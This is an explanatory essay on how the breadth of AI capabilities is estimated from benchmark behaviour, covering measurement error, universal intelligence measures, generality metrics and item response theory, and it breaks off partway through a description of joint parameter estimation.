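# Measuring the Breadth of AI Capabilities from Behaviour, and the Limits of the Measurement

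## What is measured when an AI system is tested

The breadth of an AI system is the range of tasks it can perform. Developers, researchers and regulators estimate it mainly from behaviour. They give the system a test, score its answers, and infer from the scores how it would do on tasks outside the test. The test is usually a benchmark, a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They most often test large language models, which produce text in reply to text and can attempt almost any task that a person can put in writing. The methods come partly from computer science and partly from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities through tests.

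A benchmark typically holds a few hundred or a few thousand questions or tasks, but people usually make much broader claims from the score. "This model can program", for example, covers every program that somebody might ask for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement error, treats a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems, and another draw would rank the same models somewhat differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The trade outlet Executive Gov summarizes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is closer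 to what most users of a score want, but a population of similar coding questions may still leave out much of what a programmer does.

### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system did on a given test. Capability is a stable property of the system that explains and predicts its success on a kind of task under stated conditions. A system can perform below its capability. In 2023 a test suggested that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become worse at a coding task between two updates. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite the explanation that the model had changed how it formatted its code and the scoring rule could not handle the new format. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the model had lost a capability.

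Performance can also overstate capability. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules about syntax, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on items for which those rules give the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its right answers were weak evidence of causal reasoning.

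A single answer is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists reasons a model can fail an item other than a lack of capability, including ambiguous wording and a fault in the software that extracts the answer. It therefore defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of items that share the same structured conditions.

### Success if the system tried

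Harding and Sharadin begin with the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the procedure for sampling the model's output. This view explains how a model can have a capability that a poor prompt conceals. But it would also credit a model with a capability when it succeeds by accident, for example by copying the answer from the prompt.

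Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to add a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant items when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. They use "trying" as shorthand for output that is best explained this way, and they take no position on whether models have intentions.

They also offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is, its output should change when the evaluator alters something relevant to the task, but not when the alteration is irrelevant. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". Now suppose the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question. Its answer to 23 + 34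 would still be correct, but it would also answer 57 after the numbers changed, so it was not trying to add. In the full procedure, the evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test, computes the success rate on the rest, and repeats the exercise under several sets of background conditions. Reliable success under any one set is enough to credit the model with the capability.

It is difficult to establish from behaviour whether a model "tried" to do a task. Harding and Sharadin concede that a behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may matter, so there is no irrelevant change to make. Behaviour also never settles which explanation of an output is best. If a model attempts only a few of the items, those may well be the ones that are easy for it, and the success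 rate among attempts would then overstate its ability.

The hardest case is a model that never tries. If developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt draws an attempt from it, "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and point to a fix from the philosophical literature. For a model to be able to do X, some action must be practically available to it that, if tried, would typically result in its doing X. They interpret availability for a language model as the probability that it produces text that counts as the action. This seems reasonable, but it replaces a question about trying with a question about how low that probability can be before the action counts as unavailable.

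Researchers answer that question differently. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reserves "accuracy" for success in a single attempt and uses "capability" for whether a correct answer exists anywhere among the responses that a model can generate. In practice its cut-off is a success probability of between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. If *p* is the probability of success in one attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

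1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Counting a model as able to do a task therefore requires a minimum success rate. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program that picks every word fragment at random. Because it has some chance of producing any text, it would count as able to do everything if there were no minimum. The right minimum depends on the use. One success in a hundred is valuable if software can pick out the correct answer, but of little use if nobody can identify it.

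A single pass rate does not show this distinction. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an artificial example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model at first solves nine tasks on every attempt. It could then get worse by failing three of them every time while still reliably solving the other six, or by solving each of the nine on only some attempts. Either change could lower the pass rate to 60%, but a user who can retry and check the results loses a third of the solvable tasks in the first case and none in the second.

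### Success as demands change

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. On this view, a mathematical capability is how the probability of a right answer changes as problems become more demanding. The paper writes this probability as *p*(*v* | π, θ), where *v* is the behaviour of interest, π represents the relevant properties of the task and its context, and θ represents the properties of the system.

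A measurement of a disposition then requires three steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about which properties of the context cause success or failure.
2. Define and measure those properties independently of how the system performs.
3. Vary them systematically and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For arithmetic, the properties might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or a surface. An evaluator might use it to find the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

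Most benchmarks skip all three steps. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with whatever is available: a piece of chocolate that may melt, a hand that may flinch, and some tubes of unknown liquid with a mark on each. If five of eight indicators respond, the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The number rises with the heat of the tea, but it depends on the choice of indicators and has no meaning outside the range they cover. They make the same criticism of most uses of item response theory in AI. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together.

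Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, from propensities, which are tendencies to act in a certain way and vary with incentives. In practice, an evaluator who sees a model fail still has to work out whether the task was too hard or the model was disinclined to do it. The researchers acknowledge that no mature theory specifies which features of a problem make it hard for a language model.

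Under both accounts, a capability must belong to a definite system. A glass is just as fragile inside a protective box, but the glass and box together are less fragile. Likewise, a bare model and the same model with content filters and a search tool are different systems with different capabilities. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore ask evaluators to state the "operational context" of a test, which includes the settings, tools and computing budget.

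The dispositional account looks more useful than the conditional account for studying breadth, because it gives a curve showing how far success extends rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The conditional account is still better for guarding against accidental success. Neither provides a common unit of demand for tasks as different as arithmetic and translation, and any overall measure of breadth needs something like one.

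### The vocabulary of measurement

The difficulty of an item is how much it takes to get it right. For example, multiplying two six-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two single digits. A task distribution is the weighting that sets how much each kind of task counts in a score. Suppose a model solves 90% of programming problems in Python and 50% of those in Fortran. The same model scores 86% if one problem in ten is in Fortran and the rest are in Python, and 70% if half are in each language.

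Reliability is the consistency of a test. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, although it is wrong. (When Harding and Sharadin write that a model succeeds "reliably", they mean the consistency of the model, which is a separate matter.) Statisticians express the reliability of a test as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. If a test has reliability ρ, a test *K* times as long, made of comparable items, has reliability

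*K*ρ / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

By this formula, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200. Even a reliable benchmark leaves the order of models with close scores uncertain. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the reliability is 0.90. The 95% interval around each model's score is then about 3.2 points either way, so two models closer than that may swap ranks if the test is repeated.

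Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which an evaluator can observe directly, with "mathematical reasoning", which can only be inferred. A test may be an excellent measure of that accuracy but a poor measure of reasoning. The problem appears to be common. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which nearly half had targets that were undefined or whose definitions were contested. More data will not settle what a test measures. Truong and Koyejo explain in *AI Measurement Science* that quite different underlying structures can imply the same pattern of responses, so evaluators have to build the case for validity from several kinds of evidence.

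The kind of number a test produces also matters. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI.

| Scale | Meaningful comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Places on a leaderboard: first beats second by an unknown margin |
| Interval | Order and differences, with an arbitrary zero | A capability score from an item response model |
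| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios, with a true zero | Energy used in training: 200 kWh is twice 100 kWh |

The percentage of right answers is a ratio scale for counting right answers, but it may be only an ordinal scale for capability. A system that scores 80% need not be twice as capable as one that scores 40%, and a rise from 40% to 50% need not reflect the same gain in capability as a rise from 80% to 90%.

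### How hard, and how many kinds

A single test score mixes how difficult a task a system can manage with how many kinds of task it can manage. For example, an imaginary test might have ten kinds of task, each at ten levels of difficulty. System A succeeds at the five easiest levels of every kind and scores 50%. System B also scores 50%, by succeeding at all ten levels of five kinds and failing completely at the other five.

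Breadth is how wide a range of tasks a system can perform, given a stated set of tasks and a stated standard of success. If the standard is to pass the fifth level, A has a breadth of ten kinds of task and B has a breadth of five, but if the standard is to pass the eighth level, A has a breadth of zero and B still has five. Which system is broader therefore depends on the standard. The set of tasks matters just as much, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests making it explicit by saying that a model has a given capability over a given domain of inputs.

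Generality is how evenly a system succeeds across different tasks of similar difficulty. A is perfectly general in this sense and B is not. A system that managed only the easiest level of all ten kinds of task would be as general as A but far less capable. Perrier concludes that a single linear scale of capability might not exist when one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

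Capability volume is breadth pictured as the size of the region of task space in which a system succeeds. A and B each fill 50 cells, so their volumes are equal. The term seems to have no agreed definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) perhaps comes closest to a formal one. It divides the space of tasks by a model's probability of success into tasks that are practically impossible for it, tasks it solves dependably, and a frontier in between. Measuring the size of such a region also requires deciding how much each part of the space counts, and that choice can determine which system has the larger volume. If the five kinds of task that B can do carried 80% of the weight, B would fill 80% of the space and A would still fill 50%.

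### Error that more testing removes, and error that it leaves

Some error in a test score is luck: which items the evaluator happened to draw, and which answer the model happened to generate. Such errors fall in both directions and average out as the test grows. Other errors push the same way every time. If *n* items are independent draws from the same source, the expected squared error of the estimate is

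*b*² + *s*²/*n*,

where *s*² is the variance of the score on a single item and *b* is the bias, the gap between the average that the test would reach with endless items and the quantity the evaluator wants to know. More items shrink the second term and leave *b* alone. Irreducible error is the part that stays however many more tests of the same kind an evaluator runs. (The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter applies the word "irreducible" to the luck in a single graded answer, which does average out over many answers.)

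Suppose a system would succeed on 60% of the tasks that matter, but the benchmark consists of multiple-choice versions on which it succeeds 70% of the time. Increasing the benchmark from 100 items to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 4.6 points to under half a point. The expected score is still 10 points too high, so the narrower margin of error makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

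This kind of bias can be unintentional. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* distinguishes such unintended threats to validity from deliberate manipulation, in which people adapt to the test to score well on it. Repeating the test removes neither problem, and agreement between evaluators does not rule out bias, because they may share it. For example, language models that judge other models' answers often favour whichever answer comes first. Two judges with this bias will agree with each other, and more comparisons in the same order will not expose it. Showing a judge the same pair in reverse order does expose it, because a judge that strongly prefers the first position will then choose the other answer.

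## Formal definitions of breadth over a space of tasks

To judge how far a test score is from the truth, an evaluator needs a definition of breadth that does not depend on the test. The usual definition is an average. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes it as an expected result over a set of tasks. With slightly different letters, the formula is

*E*(*j*) = Σ *p*(*t*) *R*(*j*, *t*),

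where *j* is a system, the sum runs over every task *t* in the set, *R* is the result that the system can expect on the task, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the task distribution. If *R* is 1 when the system meets a stated standard and 0 when it does not, *E* is the weighted share of the tasks that the system can perform.

As with capability volume, the choice of weights can decide which system scores higher. Take a smaller version of systems A and B from the previous section, with six levels of difficulty. A succeeds at every task on levels 1 to 3 and at none on levels 4 to 6, while B succeeds at half of the tasks on every level. B averages 0.5 whatever the weights. A averages 0.5 if all levels count equally, 0.25 if levels 4 to 6 carry three quarters of the weight, and 0.75 if levels 1 to 3 carry three quarters of it.

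### Why equal weights do not help

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning and search, show that all systems would look the same if we included every conceivable task and counted them all equally. We therefore can't avoid choosing weights this way. Suppose a system sees two yes-or-no outcomes and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two outcomes are, one sequence continues with "yes" and another with "no", so any rule for predicting the third is right in exactly four of the eight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with eight equally likely situations, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2, the same as guessing.

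This result requires a strict condition, which Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for algorithms that search for the best input to an unknown function. All such algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that reshuffling a function's outputs among its inputs always gives a function in the set. In a landscape whose heights had been reshuffled at random, a climber could learn nothing from the slope, because a peak might stand right next to the lowest point. They report that only a negligible share of all possible sets are closed under permutation and that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

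Some systems can therefore be better than others on the tasks that people actually have. But *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a further theorem, which compares search algorithms over all possible weightings instead of all possible functions. An algorithm that does better under some weightings does correspondingly worse under the rest. So an evaluator who picks weights that favour a system shows little about it without an independent reason for those weights.

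### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The best-known attempt to provide such a reason comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn the description into a formula. An environment is a computable process that receives the system's actions and returns observations and rewards, with the total reward capped at 1. Chess can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing coin tosses. The measure is

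Υ(*j*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) *V*(*j*, *e*),

where the sum runs over all such environments *e*, and *V* is the total reward that system *j* can expect in *e*. *K*(*e*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can do so.

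Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, as much as 1,024 20-bit environments combined. Legg and Hutter give two reasons for this scheme. A uniform distribution is impossible because there are infinitely many environments, and the scheme rewards systems for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

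Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. That program can exploit basic patterns in many environments, so ranking it above Deep Blue matches the ordinary idea of breadth.

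Legg and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that their weights are not uniform, so the standard theorems do not apply. This is correct, but they still have to defend their choice of weights. This is difficult partly because *K* depends on the programming language (formally, the "reference machine"). Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for long programs. But Hernández-Orallo points out that short programs get most of the weight, and he concludes that the formula can produce virtually any performance measure, depending on the machine. For example, if a machine had a two-bit program for chess, chess would have a weight of 1/4 and Deep Blue would score well. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how systems compare. They expect the effect to be minor for highly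 intelligent systems if the machines are simple, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

The measure also gives very little weight to complex environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but a system's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an intricate environment that is trivially easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the system does. They chose to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to explanations of an environment, not to ways of succeeding in it. Hernández-Orallo prefers to base difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable solution.

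No program can compute *K* in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly. Legg and Hutter propose to approximate it by testing systems on a large sample of generated environments and replacing *K* with a computable quantity that also accounts for running time. An employer could not use even a perfect approximation to judge how well a system covers office tasks, because those tasks would have almost no weight in the measure.

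### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to sort tasks by difficulty before weighting them. The average then becomes

*E*(*j*) = Σ *p*(*h*) *E*ₕ(*j*),

where *p*(*h*) is the weight of difficulty level *h* and *E*ₕ is the average result on tasks at that level. A plot of *E*ₕ against *h* is an agent characteristic curve. A's curve stays at 1 through level 3 and then drops to 0, while B's is flat at 0.5. The curve shows a difference that their equal averages hide.

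Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, use the example of a calculator to explain why difficulty matters. A pocket calculator cannot multiply numbers that exceed its digit capacity, but people still consider it general for multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. A system can therefore fail at many tasks and still be general, if the tasks it fails are the hard ones.

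Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define capability as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where ψ(*h*) is the system's average success at difficulty *h*. This is a number calculated from performance, so it estimates capability in the sense of a stable property only if the test conditions let the system show what it can do. If each of the six levels is one unit wide, A and B both have an area of 3. The area does not depend on how many items the test has at each level. An evaluator who added a hundred easy items would change the average score but would not change the area, as long as the success rate at each level stayed the same. The area still contains a weighting, however, because it counts every unit of difficulty equally.

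### Generality as the inverse of spread

The two studies measure generality differently. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use the variation in results among tasks of the same difficulty:

γ = 1 / Σ σₕ²,

where σₕ² is the variance of the system's results at difficulty *h*. At each level A either solves everything or solves nothing, so every variance is 0 and its generality is infinite. B solves half of the tasks at each level. If each result is simply a success or a failure, the variance is 0.25 at every level, the sum is 1.5 and the generality is about 0.67.

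A system C that fails every task on levels 1 to 3 and solves every task on levels 4 to 6 would also have variances that are all 0. The formula would therefore count it as infinitely general, even though it fails every easy task.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far a curve departs from a single downward step. They first calculate

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*,

which is larger when the successes lie at higher difficulties. The spread *S* and the generality Γ are then

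*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/*S*.

For A, *M* is 4.5 and Ψ² is 9, so the spread is 0. For B, *M* is 9 and the spread is 3. The 2021 study also rescales generality to run from −1 to +1, where a system whose success rate is unrelated to difficulty scores 0.

| System | Levels solved | Capability | Spread | Generality (2021) | Rescaled generality | Generality (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of 1–3, none of 4–6 | 3 | 0 | Infinite | +1 | Infinite |
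| B | Half of every level | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | None of 1–3, all of 4–6 | 3 | 4.24 | 0.24 | −1 | Infinite |

The later formula ranks these systems more sensibly. It is also useful in practice, because a system with a spread of 0 that solves a task also solves every easier task, so a user can predict its successes from difficulty alone. But the formula uses only the average success at each level of difficulty. B might solve five kinds of task perfectly and fail at another five, or it might solve a random half of the tasks of every kind. The spread is 3 in either case, so an evaluator would still have to look at the individual tasks to tell a specialist from an unreliable generalist.

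### Generality in people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their formulas to several sets of test results, partly to find out whether more capable test-takers are less general. Psychologists have debated since the early twentieth century the related hypothesis that a common factor explains less of the variation in test scores among more able groups of people.

The researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty. The mean rescaled generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them had a negative value, meaning they tended to do better on the harder mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03. On a test of letter sequences, 48 people had a mean generality of 0.45, and the more capable people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36). Two of the 12 computer programs on the same test solved some difficult sequences by looking for arithmetic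 progressions. They had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they missed simple sequences that followed other patterns.

In a comparison of object recognition, humans were more capable and more general than macaques and six neural networks. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but the researchers warn that the test's narrow range of difficulty might have produced it. On another test, set in simple artificial environments, a group of learning programs had about the same capability as a group of humans but higher generality.

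Ten rats had to distinguish a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. If memory load made the task hard, each rat should have done well up to some number of odours and then failed. Instead, most rats' performance barely changed as the number of odours increased. Their low generality might mean that they had no general ability on the task or that the number of odours was a poor measure of its difficulty, and the formula cannot distinguish between these explanations.

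The choice of difficulty measure also changed the results for 419 programs that classify iris flowers. When the researchers rated a flower as difficult if similar flowers belonged to other species, the most capable program was a neural network. The most capable program was a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, when they rated difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most general program also differed between the two measures. None of these experiments tested a modern language model, so they are evidence about the method more than about the generality of current AI.

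### Why capability volume depends on the scale

With several abilities, an evaluator can extend area to volume. For an example with two abilities, suppose one system reaches level 4 in mathematics and level 1 in writing, and another reaches level 2 in both. If each system can do every task up to its level in each ability, its profile encloses a rectangle. The areas are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the two systems appear equally broad.

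Replacing each level *x* with 2ˣ preserves the order of the levels, but the profiles become (16, 2) and (4, 4), with areas of 32 and 16. The first system now appears twice as broad. Other scales favour the second system. If each original level *x* becomes log₂(1 + *x*), the areas are about 2.3 and 2.5.

| Scale | Area of profile (4, 1) | Area of profile (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original levels | 4 | 4 |
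| 2 to the power of the level | 32 | 16 |
| log₂(1 + level) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Level plus 1 | 10 | 9 |

The last row shows that even an interval scale is not enough, because its zero is arbitrary and moving it changes which area is larger. Comparing volumes requires a ratio scale for every ability, or an independent reason to use a particular zero and unit for each. To average the levels instead of multiplying them, the evaluator would have to decide how much a level in one ability is worth in another.

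Some comparisons hold under any change of scale that keeps the levels in order. A system with the profile (4, 2) can do everything that a system with the profile (2, 2) can do, and more. But if each system is ahead in one ability, which one has the larger volume can depend on the scale.

### Can generality do without a fixed set of tasks?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality and drop two other assumptions, "stability" (that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters) and "realism" (that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence). They define generality as expected performance over a task distribution *Q*, which is the average given at the start of this section.

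The main illustration has three engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The "generality engineer" optimises for all three sports. The "stability engineer" optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The "realism engineer" assumes that a hidden set of numbers, an "athletic intelligence", determines performance in all three sports, but cannot find a set that satisfies the sports' conflicting demands.

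The comparison is unfair to the stability engineer, whose robot fails because the test includes sports other than handball and badminton. The generality engineer also works from a list, which happens to contain every sport on the test. If somebody added fencing, the generality engineer's robot might fail too. Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluator needs only "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" at the time of the evaluation. But a sample has to represent some population, and *Q* specifies that population. Their argument is a good reason to update the tasks as uses change, but evaluators still need to state a task distribution each time.

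They have a better case for rejecting the need for a latent intelligence, although the robot example does not support it. Three numbers, one for the robot's skill at each sport, would satisfy their formal definition of a hidden set of numbers, so the realism engineer need not fail. A stronger argument is that an evaluator can calculate a curve and its spread from results and difficulty ratings without assuming anything about what causes the results. This argument works if the ratings come from features of the tasks, such as the size of a maze, but not if they come from an item response model, which assumes a latent ability.

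The paper is also inconsistent about what generality is. After defining it as an average, Dhar and colleagues reject any measure that depends only on the average, because one system may fail at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They then define generality as the inverse of spread and credit the idea to the 2021 study, but their formula for spread is a different one:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*,

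where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the system's successes. This spread grows as a system solves more levels. On the six-level test, A has a spread of 1.5 and B has a spread of 3, while a system that solves everything has a spread of 4.24. The perfect system would therefore count as the least general of the three. Under the 2021 formula its spread is 0. Evaluators who want to use generality in this sense should use the 2021 formula.

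### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Most benchmarks do not state a task distribution, but their items imply one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. Each of a benchmark's *n* items has a weight of 1/*n* at its difficulty, and the usual score is the system's average success under those weights. A benchmark with mostly easy items therefore mostly measures success on easy items, whether or not its designers intended that.

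Sun and colleagues describe two resulting problems. One is "measure mismatch", which occurs when the benchmark's weights differ from the ones the evaluator wants. They measure it with the Wasserstein distance *W*, the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the desired distribution. If the difference in performance between two models changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, then the difference on the benchmark is within *L* × *W* of the difference under the desired weights. With *L* = 1 and *W* = 0.10, the benchmark can misstate a model's lead by up to 10 percentage points, so a lead of more than 10 points under the desired weights cannot reverse on the benchmark.

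A "coverage gap" is a stretch of the scale with no items. If a model improves only within such a stretch, its score may not change. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no amount of repeated testing on the same items can reliably detect an improvement no wider than the largest gap. An evaluator can remove the resulting error only by adding items of the missing difficulty.

To see how common these problems are, they examined 25 benchmarks in seven domains, including mathematics, coding, science and medicine. For most, they ran 12 language models of widely varying size up to 32 times on each item. For benchmarks that test agents, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. They used an item response model to estimate difficulty from these responses and compared each benchmark with an even spread of items.

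Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. A large benchmark could still have a lopsided distribution, and a small one could be fairly even:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
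| CORE-Bench Hard (agents) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

The researchers also tested a way to fill the gaps. A language model rewrote existing items to reach a target difficulty, other models attempted the new versions so that the researchers could estimate their difficulty, and human experts reviewed the selected items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with the 35% reduction that perfectly placed items would have produced.

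The mismatch figures need more caution than the gaps, because an even spread may not be what an evaluator wants. Sun and colleagues defend it as a default when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. They prove that it is the only distribution that preserves the models' average difference even in the worst case. But whether a spread is even depends on the scale, just as volume does. If difficulties are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the evaluator squares them, half the items end up below 0.25. Sun and colleagues also rescale each benchmark separately, so a difficulty of 0.5 on one may not match 0.5 on another.

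Even a justified scale of difficulty would cover only one aspect of breadth, because a benchmark could have items at every difficulty and still contain only multiplication problems. The items' positions on the scale are also uncertain, because they are estimated from the responses of a limited number of models.

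## How item response theory estimates ability and its error

Item response theory, which Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, also gives each estimate a margin of error. Psychologists developed the method for human examinations, and it is used in the GRE and the GMAT, two American admissions tests. AI researchers now use it to compare language models, shorten benchmarks and find faulty items.

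### From a table of answers to a curve

The method starts with a table that has a row for each language model and a column for each item. A cell contains 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. In an example from Truong and Koyejo, 100 models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which gives 100,000 cells. The average of a row is that model's usual benchmark score. The columns show which items many models got right and which items few did.

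The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a right answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *e* is about 2.718. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *e*.

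The Rasch model assigns the same ability to any two test-takers that solve the same number of items on the same test, even if they solve different items. Truong and Koyejo therefore argue that evaluators are justified in using total scores only if the Rasch model holds.

On many benchmarks, some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this with a discrimination *a* for each item:

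*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A higher discrimination makes an item's curve steeper around its difficulty and gives a right answer on that item more weight. Suppose three items have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A model that solves only the first two has a weighted total of 3, while a model that solves only the last two has a total of 1.5. Both models solve two of the three items, but the first gets a higher ability estimate because its weighted total is higher.

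In a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model will sometimes guess correctly. The three-parameter model adds a floor *c*:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

With four options, *c* might be about 0.25. The probability of success when ability equals difficulty is then 62.5% instead of 50%.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | Discrimination 2, no guessing | Discrimination 1, guessing 0.25 |
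|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 34% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 91% |

The extra parameters matter most for close comparisons. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. Ranking the language models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% to 31% of them by more than ten places, depending on the benchmark. However, *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both the Rasch and the two-parameter model to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The two-parameter model fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

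All three models assume "local independence", which means that once ability is known, a right answer on one item gives no further information about the answer to another. Several questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, because a single misreading may affect all of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends treating such questions as a single unit. An evaluator who counts them separately will overestimate how much information the test provides.

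### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

At the start, the evaluator knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties. For any proposed set of values, the curve gives a probability for the result in each cell, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole table. The software looks for the values that make this likelihood as high as possible. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this in alternating steps:

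1. Start with rough values based on the answers.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the best ability for each model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best parameters for each item.
4. Rescale the numbers to a standard zero and unit, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

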